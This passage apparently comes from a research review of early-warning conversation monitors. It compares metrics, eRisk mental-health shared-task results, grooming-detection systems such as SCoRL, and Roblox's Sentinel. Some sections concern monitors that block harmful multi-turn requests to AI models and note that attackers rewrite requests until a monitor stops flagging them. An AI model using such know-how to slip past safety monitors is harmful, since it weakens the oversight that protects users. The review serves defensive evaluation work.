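| Turn-trained version | 34% | 28% | 38% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 84% |
| Trained on whole-conversation labels | 28% | 63% | 9% | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 61% |
| Intention Analysis with GPT-OSS-120B | 32% | 64% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2% |

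TurnGate ranks first under all three credit functions, but the order of the other monitors varies. The monitor trained on whole-conversation labels beats the turn-trained version with linear credit and loses to it with the other two. Intention Analysis comes second with linear credit even though it blocks 98% of benign conversations, so Shen and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the harmful score and the share of benign conversations that get through. They call this F1, although it doesn't combine precision and recall as F1 usually does. On this measure, with linear credit, TurnGate scores 0.70 and Intention Analysis 0.045.

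None of the three functions establishes how bad a premature block is. If early blocks get no credit, stopping a real attacker one turn too soon scores the same as giving them the dangerous answer, which few companies would accept. Under the other two functions, the credit depends on the length of the attack. With linear credit, a block one turn early earns 0.5 if the closure turn is 2 and 0.9 if it is 10, though the user loses one harmless reply in each case. Shen and colleagues' training objective is more flexible because it has separate penalties for false alarms, misses and early blocks, and scales only the early-block penalty by the missing credit.

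The reported average distance in turns between the block and the closure turn has the same weakness as speed. It covers only the conversations a monitor blocks, so a few well-timed blocks are enough for an excellent figure. Llama Guard 3 had the lowest distance, 0.33 turns, but missed 99.8% of harmful conversations.

Nobody can calculate these scores on eRisk's data, which has only one label per user.

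### Alarms that a monitor takes back

The metrics so far, like eRisk's rules, treat the first alarm as final. A ban or a call to the police is hard to undo, but a monitor that has only made the assistant more careful can keep reading the conversation and withdraw its alarm. Rewarding the monitor for withdrawing an alarm requires a different kind of score.

Such a score exists in research on conversational derailment, where a system reads an online discussion comment by comment and forecasts whether it will end in a personal attack. *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019) introduced a model for this and acknowledged a limitation of giving each conversation one label, since a discussion that goes wrong can get back on track. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, turned part of that objection into a metric called forecast recovery. A recovery occurs when the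 system raises an alarm at some point but forecasts a calm ending by the last comment it reads. It is correct if no attack follows and incorrect if one does:

recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) ÷ all conversations

Tran and colleagues tested 13 models on discussions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, half of which ended in an attack. Google's Gemma2 and Mistral 7B were almost equally accurate, but Mistral had the better recovery score. In another test, removing the models' ability to use conversational context changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points and recovery by about 6. Recovery therefore seems to measure something that accuracy misses.

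However, a model can also improve its recovery score by raising more false alarms that it later takes back. CRAFT, an older recurrent network, had the highest recovery score and the lowest accuracy of the 13 models. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, given that half the discussions stayed calm.

| Model | Accuracy | Calm discussions flagged | Recovery, in percentage points | False alarms withdrawn | Correct alarms withdrawn |
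|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 55.5% | +4.9 | 43% | 18% |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 34.2% | +1.8 | 49% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 34.6% | +2.9 | 47% | 14% |

CRAFT withdrew a smaller share of its false alarms than Gemma2 did, but it had many more of them. Recovery is divided by all conversations, so a model with more false alarms to withdraw can score higher. The shares in the last two columns measure more fairly how well a model reconsiders. Mistral still does better than Gemma2 on this comparison because it withdrew fewer of its correct alarms.

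Recovery also does not measure how long an alarm lasted. A false alarm that lasts for one comment scores the same as one that lasts for twenty, if both are withdrawn by the end. Tran and colleagues explain that scoring each change of forecast would require judging at every comment whether the discussion was heading for an attack, and that such labels are very hard to obtain because they are so subjective.

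The same field measures earliness by the mean horizon, the average number of comments between a correct alarm and the attack. A moderator can use it to estimate how much warning to expect. Like ERDE, it favours systems that raise alarms on little evidence. CRAFT had the longest mean horizon, 4.7 comments, and Gemma2, the most accurate model, had the shortest, 3.9.

If a monitor can't withdraw an alarm, it has to wait before raising one to take account of a tense discussion calming down. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers forecast attacks in 84 discussions, revealing one comment at a time. In their second round, the volunteers flagged 15.6% of calm discussions, compared with 36.2% for the best model, at similar accuracy, but they missed more attacks. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms and 24% of the volunteers',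 although the model itself estimated the tension. Kim and colleagues then had a language model simulate how a tense discussion might continue, and held back the alarm when a recovery looked plausible. This substantially reduced false alarms without lowering accuracy.

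## What the shared tasks on early risk detection found

A shared task is a research competition in which every team works on the same data and the organisers, who withhold the answers, score all the entries the same way. The eRisk competitions have tested this kind of early detection every year since 2017, mostly on social media users at risk of depression, self-harm or addiction. Because dozens of systems read the same posts under the same rules, the results show how soon systems can raise correct alarms and what mistakes they make.

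### One post at a time

At the start of a test, the eRisk server sends each team the first post by every user in the test set. For each user, the team returns a risk score and a decision on whether to raise an alarm. The server releases the next posts only after it receives these answers, so no system can look ahead (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2021*). An alarm is final, and the team's later decisions about that user don't count. If the team hasn't raised an alarm for a user, it can still do so in any later round. Each team can enter several versions of its system, called runs.

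In a second kind of evaluation, the organisers rank all the users by risk score after a set number of rounds and check whether the truly risky ones are near the top. Parapar and colleagues imagine an expert inspecting the top of the list and deciding what to do.

The server waits as long as a team needs, so processing time doesn't affect the scores. In 2025 the fastest team took eight and a half hours and the slowest just over nine days. Even the slowest team averaged about three seconds per Reddit discussion, which is fast enough to monitor people who post every few days.

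The competition began with depression in 2017 and added anorexia in 2018. In 2019 it added self-harm and began releasing posts one at a time instead of in large chunks. It added gambling in 2021 and replaced isolated posts with whole discussions in 2025. *eRisk 2026* (Perez, Parapar and Wang, 2026) describes the tenth edition, in which systems had to interview simulated patients, detect depression from discussions, and rank sentences by relevance to ADHD symptoms.

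### Self-harm, 2019 to 2021

Eight teams entered the first self-harm task, in 2019. The UNSL laboratory did best, and it later came first on the gambling data that Thompson and Errecalde criticised. Its classifier, SS3, gives each word a value for each category and adds up the values as posts arrive. *UNSL at eRisk 2019* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) presents SS3 as a single approach to anorexia, self-harm and depression. Martinez Castano (2021), whose team won in 2020, describes the system as extremely fast but only modestly accurate.

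The winning team, Martinez Castano, Htait and colleagues, used BERT, a language model that reads each word in the context of its neighbours, and trained a separate classifier for each task. In 2020 they had the best precision, F1, latency-weighted F1 and ERDE against 11 other participants. Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues report that most participants in the first four years had an F1 below 0.7.

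For 2021 the organisers combined the users from the two earlier self-harm tasks into a training set of 145 people who had harmed themselves and 618 controls. The test set had 152 people who had harmed themselves and 1,296 controls. The system in *UPV-Symanto at eRisk 2021* (2021), built on the same family of language models as BERT, had the best ERDE5 and tied for first place on speed. But *NLP-UNED at eRisk 2021* (2021) reports fast and competent results from a much simpler classifier, which used word counts, first-person pronouns, sentiment and a list of self-harm terms. These systems are now several generations old, but the simpler one's results suggest that much of the signal lay in what people wrote about and how often they wrote about themselves.

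### Depression, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 each round released an entire Reddit discussion the user had taken part in, including everyone else's comments. A sentence that looks neutral by itself may express hopelessness when it answers someone's plea for support. The test set had 102 depressed users and 807 controls, and 12 teams entered a total of 50 runs. The table shows each team's best run by F1 and the median round in which that run raised its correct alarms.

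| Team | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median alarm round | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HIT-SCIR | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.82 |
| ELiRF-UPV | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 7 | 0.78 |
| HU | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 11 | 0.72 |
| UET-Psyche-Warriors | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 16 | 0.68 |
| PJs-team | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 17 | 0.66 |
| Lotu-Ixa | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 |
| COTECMAR-UTB | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 69 | 0.29 |
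| SINAI-UJA | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.38 |
| NYCUNLP | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 18 | 0.31 |
| FU-TU-DFKI | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.28 |
| Capy-team | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1 to 2 | 0.20 |
| DS-GT | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.20 |

Early detection is often possible on this data. The best run, by HIT-SCIR of the Harbin Institute of Technology, found about 96 of the 102 depressed users and wrongly flagged about 29 of the 807 controls. Half of its correct alarms came within eight discussions, although the average depressed user took part in nearly 400. Lotu-Ixa found 78% of the depressed users, at least half of them in the first round, and slightly more than half of its alarms were correct.

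HIT-SCIR's training data contained only isolated posts, unlike the test data, so the team had a language model invent comments that other people might have made under each training post. At test time, the system compared each post with the symptoms listed in psychiatric questionnaires such as the 21-item Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II). It kept the most worrying posts in a queue, and three models voted on the user's risk based on the whole queue.

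Nobody has shown which of these steps mattered most. ELiRF-UPV came second with a linear support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, using weighted word counts. Chiu, whose validation users came from the same 909 users, found that discarding posts unlike the BDI-II symptoms roughly doubled the ERDE50 error. The filter made control users who wrote with empathy look more depressed, and it removed the less striking posts in which some depressed users expressed their risk. HIT-SCIR trained its filter together with the rest of the system, which may be why filtering worked there.

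HIT-SCIR's five runs also show the effect of the alarm policy, because they used the same three models with different rules for raising an alarm. The quickest run had a median alarm at round 4, with about 38 false alarms and four missed users. The run with the best F1 had a median alarm at round 8, with about 29 false alarms and six missed users. Waiting four more rounds removed about a quarter of the false alarms but missed two more users. Whether the longer wait is better depends on what happens after an alarm.

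Many other systems raised far too many alarms. In 21 of the 50 runs, recall was at least 0.93 but precision was below 0.25. Eight of those runs had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11, which is the share of depressed users in the test set, so they flagged practically everyone. Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel (2025) write in *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025* that their own system tended toward overdiagnosis. The system wrongly flagged about 60% of the controls.

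The official 2026 results, as Chiu lists them, look better in this respect. Of the 16 teams that took part, ten are listed as completing every round, and their best F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. In 2025, only five of the 12 teams reached 0.71. One likely reason for the improvement is that the 2026 teams could train on the 2025 discussions. But the list leaves out the teams that didn't finish, and the top score was no higher than in 2025.

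Speed and accuracy did not conflict much among the top teams in 2026. HUGETIME had the highest F1, 0.83, with a median alarm at round 9, and UNED-GELP reached 0.82 with a median alarm at round 4. erisk-cedri needed only two rounds but had an F1 of 0.75.

### Good rankings, poor alarms

The 2021 gambling task gives the clearest example of systems that ranked users well but flagged too many of them. The test set had 164 pathological gamblers and 2,184 controls, and the task had no training data. After 100 posts, two of UNSL's runs had gamblers in all of the first 100 places, which was as far as the organisers measured. Both runs found about 95% of the gamblers, with a median alarm at post 11. But one had a precision of 0.33, with about 325 false alarms, and the other had a precision of 0.59, with about 109.

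These two results are compatible because a system can rank the riskiest people first and still set its alarm threshold so low that it flags hundreds of people further down. The organisers also checked only the first 100 places, so the other 64 gamblers could have been almost anywhere in the rest of the ranking. A system also has to raise most of its alarms long before it has read 100 posts, when its ranking may be worse.

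In *UNSL at eRisk 2021*, Loyola, Burdisso and colleagues (2021) compared three policies for deciding whether to report a user whom a classifier has called risky. They treated this decision as a separate problem from classification. Their best run had a latency-weighted F1 of 0.69, about twice that of the next team. Two runs with equally good rankings differed in precision, but they may have used different classifiers as well as different policies, so they are weaker evidence about policies than HIT-SCIR's five runs.

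In 2026 the two evaluations gave nearly opposite results. The ranking score below, NDCG@100, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the depressed users are near the top of the first 100 places.

| Team, 2026 | F1 | Precision | Median alarm round | Ranking score after 500 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HUGETIME | 0.83 | 0.80 | 9 | 0.79 |
| UNED-GELP | 0.82 | 0.79 | 4 | 0.84 |
| UET-PsyWar | 0.78 | 0.76 | 14 | 0.23 |
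| Lotu-ixa | 0.76 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.23 |
| DeepCare | 0.71 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.91 |

DeepCare had the best ranking of the ten listed teams and the lowest F1. Its precision of 0.95 suggests that it raised too few alarms. If that figure and its F1 come from the same run, it missed more than 40% of the depressed users, and it might have found many of them with a lower threshold. UET-PsyWar and Lotu-ixa raised good alarms but had very poor final rankings. Because alarms are final, a team's F1 doesn't fall if its scores deteriorate after it has made most of its decisions.

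A platform should therefore choose an evaluation that matches how it will use the monitor's output. If human analysts can review 100 users a day, they need the right 100 at the top of the list, and the alarm threshold hardly matters. If an alarm automatically changes what happens to a user, the platform needs to know that the threshold is set well, and a good ranking score is little evidence of that.

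### Interviewing simulated patients

All of these systems wait for evidence, but in a 2025 pilot task the organisers let systems seek it by talking to 12 simulated patients, or personas. The organisers created the personas by giving ChatGPT detailed instructions based on the histories of real users. Three clinical psychologists helped design the personas, interviewed them, and agreed on a BDI-II score (from 0 to 63) and up to four key symptoms for each. The personas would not diagnose themselves, so a system had to infer depression from ordinary conversation, which it could end at any point.

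Five teams submitted 13 runs. The table shows each team's run with the smallest average error, but the number of messages is an average over all of that team's runs.

| Team | Messages per interview | Average error in BDI-II points | Right severity band | Key symptoms found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SINAI-UJA | 6.5 | 4.4 | 58% | 29% |
| DS-GT | 20.8 | 6.9 | 50% | 27% |
| ixa-ave | 31.0 | 10.7 | 33% | 21% |
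| LT4SG | 10.0 | 13.9 | 33% | 6% |
| PJs-team | 7.7 | 17.0 | 33% | 25% |

Longer interviews did not give better results. SINAI-UJA used the fewest messages and had the smallest error. It used two language models, one to hold the conversation and another to read the transcript, update its estimate of each symptom and end the interview once it had enough information. PJs-team's interviews were almost as short, but its scores were off by 17 points on average. Its agent chatted about films to draw out the persona's emotions.

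The systems were much worse at identifying symptoms than at estimating severity. The best runs found 29% of a persona's four key symptoms, while picking four of the 21 symptoms at random would find 19% on average. This is a poor result, because the organisers had instructed the personas to show those symptoms repeatedly. The differences between runs are also based on only 12 personas, so placing one more in the right severity band raises the score by eight percentage points.

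The 2026 task used 20 personas, each a small fine-tuned language model. The most accurate team, pjmathematician, was off by an average of 4.7 points after about six messages, but put only 11 of the 20 in the right severity band. The band for mild depression covers only scores from 14 to 19, so an error of five points easily crosses a boundary.

Gong and Guecha describe two difficulties with these personas. When asked the same question in two sessions, one persona denied in one session that it was hard on itself and agreed in the other that it had become harder on itself. Another had a true score of 6, in the lowest band, but their two types of system gave it 28 and about 20. Gong and Guecha attribute the error to the difficulty of getting frank answers from personas that deflect questions. Real people deflect too, but their contradictions may be meaningful, whereas a language model's can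 come from random variation in its output.

Their system also had more evidence than the submitted interviews contained. For most personas it conducted 10 or 20 separate interviews, combined the results, and submitted the interviews that came closest to the consensus. The latency penalty counted only the messages in each submitted interview, about 11.5 on average. Twenty interviews of that length contain about 230 messages. A monitor on a live service has one conversation with one person and can't repeat it to see whether the answers change.

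### How far the results carry over

The labels depend on what people chose to disclose. In the self-harm tasks, positive users had explicitly written that they had harmed themselves. Losada and Crestani built the original depression collection similarly, from users who wrote that they had been diagnosed. A depressed user who never mentioned it could end up among the controls, and an alarm on that user would count as a false positive. Users who are willing to write about their condition may also be easier to detect than those who keep quiet.

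The labels also don't record when the illness began, so an alarm at post 8 may not be early in its course. Scores on this data can't show that a system warned anyone before a crisis.

Risky users are also far more common in the test sets than they would be on most platforms. They made up 10.5% of the 2021 self-harm test and 11.2% of the 2025 depression test. HIT-SCIR's best run flagged about 3.5% of its controls. Gong and Guecha cite an estimate that more than 280 million people have depression, roughly 3.5% of the world's population. If 3.5% of users had depression and the error rates stayed the same, about half of HIT-SCIR's alarms would be correct instead of 77%. For a target much rarer than depression, present in 1 user in 1,000, fewer than 3% would be correct.

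Eight rounds on eRisk also usually cover far more time and text than eight turns in a chat, so a median alarm at round 8 is no reason to expect one at turn 8. The depressed users' histories in the 2025 test covered about four years and eight months on average, and at their average pace, eight discussions take about a month. The discussions average 65 comments of 34 words each, so eight contain nearly 18,000 words from everyone involved. Eight turns with an AI assistant may take ten minutes and contain a few hundred words from the user.

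The two groups also differ in how much they write. Chiu found that depressed users in the 2025 data had produced about 2.6 times as much text as controls at every round. Unlike the final length of a conversation, this information is available from the start, so a system can fairly use it. But a monitor that learned this difference would flag talkative people sooner, and the difference may not exist on another platform.

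The last problem is that depression differs from harmful intent. Depression lasts for weeks or years and affects much of what a person writes, so a system that misses it in one post is likely to have another chance to detect it. Someone who wants help hurting another person may reveal that in a single question, or never. Depressed users also have little reason to evade a classifier, while an attacker may rewrite a request until the monitor no longer flags it. Even for users at risk of self-harm, depression is a poor proxy for intent, since most people with depression are not about to hurt themselves.

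ELiRF-UPV was able to place second using word counts because depressed users and controls tend to write about different things. But in the invented conversation about tracking tags, Dana and Chris use exactly the same words. The eRisk organisers have suggested from early on that their methods might also detect sexual predators who contact children or offenders who publish threats, but every eRisk task from 2017 to 2026 dealt with mental health or addiction.

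## Detecting grooming in chats

PAN, a series of shared tasks on the forensic analysis of text, ran an older competition on identifying sexual predators. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* describes two tasks, which were to identify the predators among all the users in a set of chat logs and to pick out the lines most distinctive of predatory behaviour. The chats had already finished, so the competition did not measure how soon a system could have recognised a predator. According to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, which describes one of the entries, the training data contained 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users, of whom 142 were predators.

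The organisers ranked the teams by two variants of F1, from the general formula

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

They set β to 0.5 for naming predators, which gives precision more weight, and to 3 for finding lines, which gives recall much more weight. A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.82 when β is 0.5 and 0.62 when β is 3.

Villatoro-Tello and colleagues had the best score for identifying predators, 0.93. Their system first picked out suspicious conversations and then decided which participant was the predator. The best score for finding the lines that showed predatory behavior was only 0.48, and the same team scored 0.0002. The team may have put little effort into this second task, but its results show that a system can identify a predator without locating the evidence. An early monitor has to do something closer to the second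 task, and without access to the rest of the chat.

### From finished chats to running ones

Researchers could not use PAN's data to measure how early a system raises an alarm. The organisers had cut each chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes, and the pieces were in no order, so a suspicious piece might have come from the first day of contact or the last. Vogt and colleagues therefore built a new dataset, PANC, by combining 497 complete grooming conversations from the ChatCoder2 collection with short segments of normal chats from PAN. They used segments because no complete normal chats were publicly available.

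Vogt and colleagues use a detector with two tiers. The first is a BERT language model that classifies the last 50 messages as grooming or not after every new message. The second raises an alarm when the number of grooming classifications among the last ten passes a threshold. They call this threshold skepticism and set it to five. A higher threshold made the alarms more precise but slower, and the detector missed more grooming chats.

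The second tier is meant to stop a single suspicious window from triggering an alarm. It offers less protection than ten independent checks would, because neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 messages. One lurid message appears in 50 consecutive windows, and if it is enough to make the classifier flag them as suspicious, it can trigger the alarm by itself.

The best version had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96 on segments. When An and colleagues trained the same kind of detector and tested it on complete grooming chats, its precision was only 0.215, mainly because there were 69 grooming chats to find, compared with 1,426 grooming segments in the first test. The published figures imply similar numbers of false alarms on the same 11,733 normal segments, about 300 in the first test and 250 in the second.

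### Teaching a monitor to wait

An and colleagues' own system is SCoRL, short for speed control reinforcement learning. It learns from turn-by-turn labels that mark sexual talk and attempts to arrange contact as risky. Only 155 of the 497 grooming chats have such labels. The team used 77 for training, nine for validation and 69 for testing.

Training has two steps. In the first, a language model reads each turn along with up to 50 earlier ones and learns to predict whether the turn is risky. In the second, An and colleagues freeze most of the model and adjust only its last layers by reinforcement learning. The monitor goes through a chat turn by turn, choosing to continue or to stop and raise an alarm, and the outcome earns a reward:

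- an alarm on a risky turn earns the speed factor from latency-weighted F1, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the alarm comes later
- an alarm on any other turn loses the same amount
- reaching the end of a normal chat without an alarm earns 1
- reaching the end of a grooming chat without an alarm loses 1

The speed factor falls at a different rate in each chat. In a grooming chat, it reaches one half after 20 risky messages. Vogt and colleagues had found that the median chat reaches that count around message 90. In such a chat, a correct alarm scores 0.88 at message 20, 0.5 at message 90 and 0.05 at message 300. A wrong alarm at message 20 loses 0.88, which discourages early guesses.

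An and colleagues also tried a flat reward of 1 for a correct alarm and −1 for a failure. That monitor was faster than SCoRL, with a speed of 0.785 against 0.569, but its precision was only 0.158 against 0.475. Removing the turn labels reduced performance far more. When every turn of a grooming chat counted as risky, the reward for an alarm was always highest at the first message, whatever it contained. The monitor therefore learned to raise its alarms there, and its precision fell to about the share of grooming chats in the test set.

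### Two scores, two winners

An and colleagues scored each system by turn and by chat. An alarm in a grooming chat counts as correct by turn only if it falls on a risky turn, and by chat wherever it falls. The middle row below shows SCoRL with only its first training step, without reinforcement learning.

| Monitor | Speed | Precision by turn | Latency-weighted F1 by turn | Precision by chat | Latency-weighted F1 by chat |
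|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-tier detector | 0.688 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.215 | 0.244 |
| Fine-tuned on turn labels | 0.631 | 0.202 | 0.211 | 0.633 | 0.489 |
| SCoRL | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.365 | 0.548 | 0.401 |

SCoRL is clearly the best when scored by turn, with ten times the precision of the two-tier detector and moderately lower speed. When scored by chat, the simpler fine-tuned model beats SCoRL on precision, recall and speed. The number of alarms of each kind, calculated from the published precision and recall, explains the reversal.

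| Monitor | Grooming chats flagged on a risky turn | Grooming chats flagged on another turn | Grooming chats missed | Normal chats flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-tier detector | 15 | 54 | 0 | 252 |
| Fine-tuned on turn labels | 22 | 47 | 0 | 40 |
| SCoRL | 59 | 9 | 1 | 56 |

Reinforcement learning made the monitor much better at choosing which turn to stop on, but not at telling grooming chats from normal ones. After training, it stopped on a risky turn in 59 of the 69 grooming chats, up from 22. It also missed one more grooming chat and flagged 16 more normal ones than before.

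SCoRL's published recall under turn scoring is 0.983, although it raised an alarm on the right turn in only 59 of 69 grooming chats. The recall figure counts only the one missed chat as a failure, while the nine alarms on the wrong turn lower the precision instead. The speed figures also favor monitors that raise alarms too early. They are the same under both kinds of scoring, so they appear to include alarms on the wrong turn, which made up 54 of the two-tier detector's 69 alarms on grooming chats.

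Which score matters depends on what the investigator does after an alarm. If the investigator reads the whole chat and keeps monitoring it, an alarm during small talk still leads to the predator, and the fine-tuned model is the better choice. If the investigator looks once, sees two people discussing school and closes the case, the early alarm has achieved nothing. SCoRL is the better choice in that case, because the chat would usually contain visible evidence by the time it raised an alarm.

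On average, both SCoRL and the two-tier detector raised their alarms within the first 20% of a grooming chat. The test chats averaged 2,050 turns, so 20% of an average chat is about 410 turns, and a child could have seen a good deal of sexual talk by then.

### One grooming chat in 10,000

SCoRL's results by chat can show roughly what would happen on a platform where grooming is rare. It flagged 68 of the 69 grooming chats, and 54.8% of its alarms were correct:

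68 ÷ 0.548 ≈ 124 alarms

124 − 68 = 56 false alarms

56 ÷ 11,733 ≈ 0.48% of normal chats

Now suppose that one chat in 10,000 is grooming, a figure chosen for illustration. A million chats would then include 100 grooming chats and 999,900 normal ones. With the same error rates,

100 × 0.986 ≈ 99 correct alarms

999,900 × 0.0048 ≈ 4,800 false alarms

99 ÷ (99 + 4,800) ≈ 2%

About 98 of every 100 people flagged would have done nothing wrong. The fine-tuned model, which raised 40 false alarms in the test instead of 56, would do only slightly better. Just under 3% of the people it flagged would be groomers.

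For half its alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one normal chat in 10,000, nearly 50 times fewer than SCoRL did. The test set is too small to confirm that any monitor has achieved this, because even one that flagged none of the 11,733 normal chats could have a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 3,900, at 95% confidence.

### Short normal chats and adult decoys

Even the 0.48% may be too optimistic, because the normal "chats" in the test are segments averaging 36 messages. Two friends who write to each other for months give a monitor many more chances to make a mistake. A normal chat as long as the average grooming chat would contain about 57 such segments. If each had an independent 0.48% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

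1 − 0.9952⁵⁷ ≈ 24%

The errors are probably not independent, since a couple who trigger one alarm are likely to trigger others. The true figure for long chats could therefore be well below 24%, but it is still likely to be far above 0.48%.

The difference in length also makes the test easier to pass. Vogt and colleagues removed every normal segment longer than 150 messages, so a rule that ignored the words and raised an alarm at message 151 would never flag a normal chat and would catch every grooming chat that lasted that long. SCoRL processes at most 51 turns at a time and has no count of earlier messages, so it isn't simply applying this rule. But when results are scored by chat, any alarm it raises after message 150 is certain to count as correct, even if nothing in the messages justified it.

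The normal chats also include few, if any, conversations between people in a relationship, which are among the most likely to be mistaken for grooming. They do include cybersex between consenting adults, which makes good hard negatives. Vogt and colleagues show two affectionate excerpts from grooming chats that their BERT-large detector flagged, and note that either could have come from an ordinary couple. On a real platform, affection would be a much weaker sign of grooming than it is in PANC.

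All the grooming chats come from Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children to catch offenders. In *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, Lykousas and Patsakis (2020) explain that the volunteers could not agree to send pictures or switch on a camera, so offenders who press for such things at once and soon move on to another child rarely appear in the data. They add that real children would have answered differently, and the offenders would have adapted to them. Vogt and colleagues note that linguists found no forceful persuasion or extortion in the decoy chats, though both occur in real grooming.

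A monitor trained on these chats may therefore be best at recognising offenders who spend weeks building trust. The test provides almost no evidence of how well the monitor would catch someone who threatens a child within ten minutes, when there is the least time to raise an alarm.

The grooming chats all come from one source and the normal chats from others, mainly internet relay chat and Omegle, a site that paired strangers. Lykousas and Patsakis warn that PAN's organisers did not remove the cues peculiar to each platform, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising where a chat took place. It could also learn to recognise the decoys, who never appear in the normal chats. The language is also dated. PANC contains no emojis, but Lykousas and Patsakis found that emojis played a part in grooming on LiveMe, a live-streaming app.

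Better data exist, but researchers can rarely use them. Vogt and colleagues know of only one earlier study with real grooming chats, which came from the children's game MovieStarPlanet, and its data are not public. In some countries, possessing such a chat is a crime. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of research published up to December 2025, found that data quality still limits detection models and that standard metrics are poorly suited to cases as rare as grooming.

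### Sentinel on Roblox

A platform can learn from its own chats. Roblox has run its Sentinel system on more than six billion messages a day since late 2024. Sentinel relies on one collection of ordinary chat from users with long, clean records and another of about 13,000 snippets of conversations that human moderators had removed for endangering children.

Sentinel converts each new message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures whether the message is closer to the harmless examples or the harmful ones. It discards messages that resemble neither and pools the scores of the user's other messages over time. Because Sentinel tracks a user, while a monitor like SCoRL tracks a single chat, it could in principle detect somebody trying the same opening on 30 different children, even if none of the chats looked suspicious by itself.

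Averaging the scores would let an offender hide a few risky messages among many harmless ones. Roblox therefore measures skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. Suppose one user sends 100 messages, of which 95 score 0 and five score 1, while another user's messages are evenly split between scores of 0 and 0.1. Both users average 0.05, but the standard formula gives a skewness of about 4.1 for the first and 0 for the second. Sending ten times as many messages in the same proportions wouldn't change either user's skewness, so users don't look riskier just because they write more.

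Skewness falls as risky messages become more common. It would be about 9.8 for a user with one risky message in 100, but 0 for a user with 50 in 100. It therefore can't be the only test, and Roblox also flags users whose messages as a whole closely match the harmful examples.

Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, then investigate the flagged users, and their decisions add new examples to the two collections. Because people check every case, some false alarms are acceptable, but not many at this scale. If Sentinel wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the roughly 111 million people who used Roblox each day in 2025, the analysts would have had to clear about 1,110 innocent people a day.

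Roblox credits Sentinel with helping its staff submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in the first half of 2025. The reports went to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police in the United States. Sentinel's early detection accounted for 35% of the cases Roblox detected in that period. Roblox put that share at nearly 70% for the 12 months to 7 August 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*.

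The increase suggests that Roblox now relies much less on complaints. It doesn't show how much grooming Sentinel misses, because the total excludes undetected cases. It also doesn't show how many of the flagged users were innocent. Roblox's evidence that the alarms are early is that many came before a user could file an abuse report. That is a different standard from a target turn, since a child may report an offender late or never.

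Other platforms can now test the method. ROOST, an organisation that distributes open safety tools, offers a second version of Sentinel that combines scores over a rolling window of each user's recent messages. It shows reviewers what caused a flag and lets a platform measure the system's performance on its own labelled chats. Each platform supplies its own examples, which should help with outdated and borrowed data.

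### Evidence from outside the company

The largest outside study of Roblox's chat, *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026), covers about two million messages recorded from public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025. It does not test Sentinel directly. Kaushik and Hasan split the messages into blocks of 50 lines, used a language model to pick out 7,254 blocks that looked unsafe, and examined samples by hand. Roblox's filter masked isolated explicit words but often left grooming and other harmful talk visible when the meaning became clear only over several messages.

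Sentinel is supposed to cover this weakness. Kaushik and Hasan could see only what players saw, so they could not tell whether Sentinel had flagged the senders for investigation. Their results show that other players, including children, could read the messages in the meantime, so a hidden flag would not have protected those children until somebody acted on it.

Reports to NCMEC also provide evidence, but they are difficult to interpret. Hawley and Durbin (2026), the senior Republican and Democrat on a US Senate subcommittee investigating Roblox, wrote that the company had reported 65,381 instances of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, more than double the 2024 number. The increase could reflect more exploitation, better detection or a lower threshold for reporting. The total is far larger than Sentinel's 1,200 reports in half a year, so the two figures probably cover different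 kinds of cases.

NCMEC has warned against judging companies by these counts. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, it complained that many companies advertise how many reports they submit while millions of reports lack basic information. Its narrower criticism of Roblox was that some reports listed several children without making clear which was the victim, and that the public had reported more cases of sadistic exploitation on Roblox than the company had.

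Roblox (2026) disputed that its reports had significant problems and asked NCMEC for the details behind the public's reports. It also gave a possible reason for the gap. If all that happens on Roblox is a suggestion to continue on another app, the company would probably have nothing it could report, even though the suggestion breaks its rules. That suggestion may be the last message a monitor receives. A monitor that waits for sexual talk, as SCoRL's labels require, would be too late if the offender moves the child elsewhere first.

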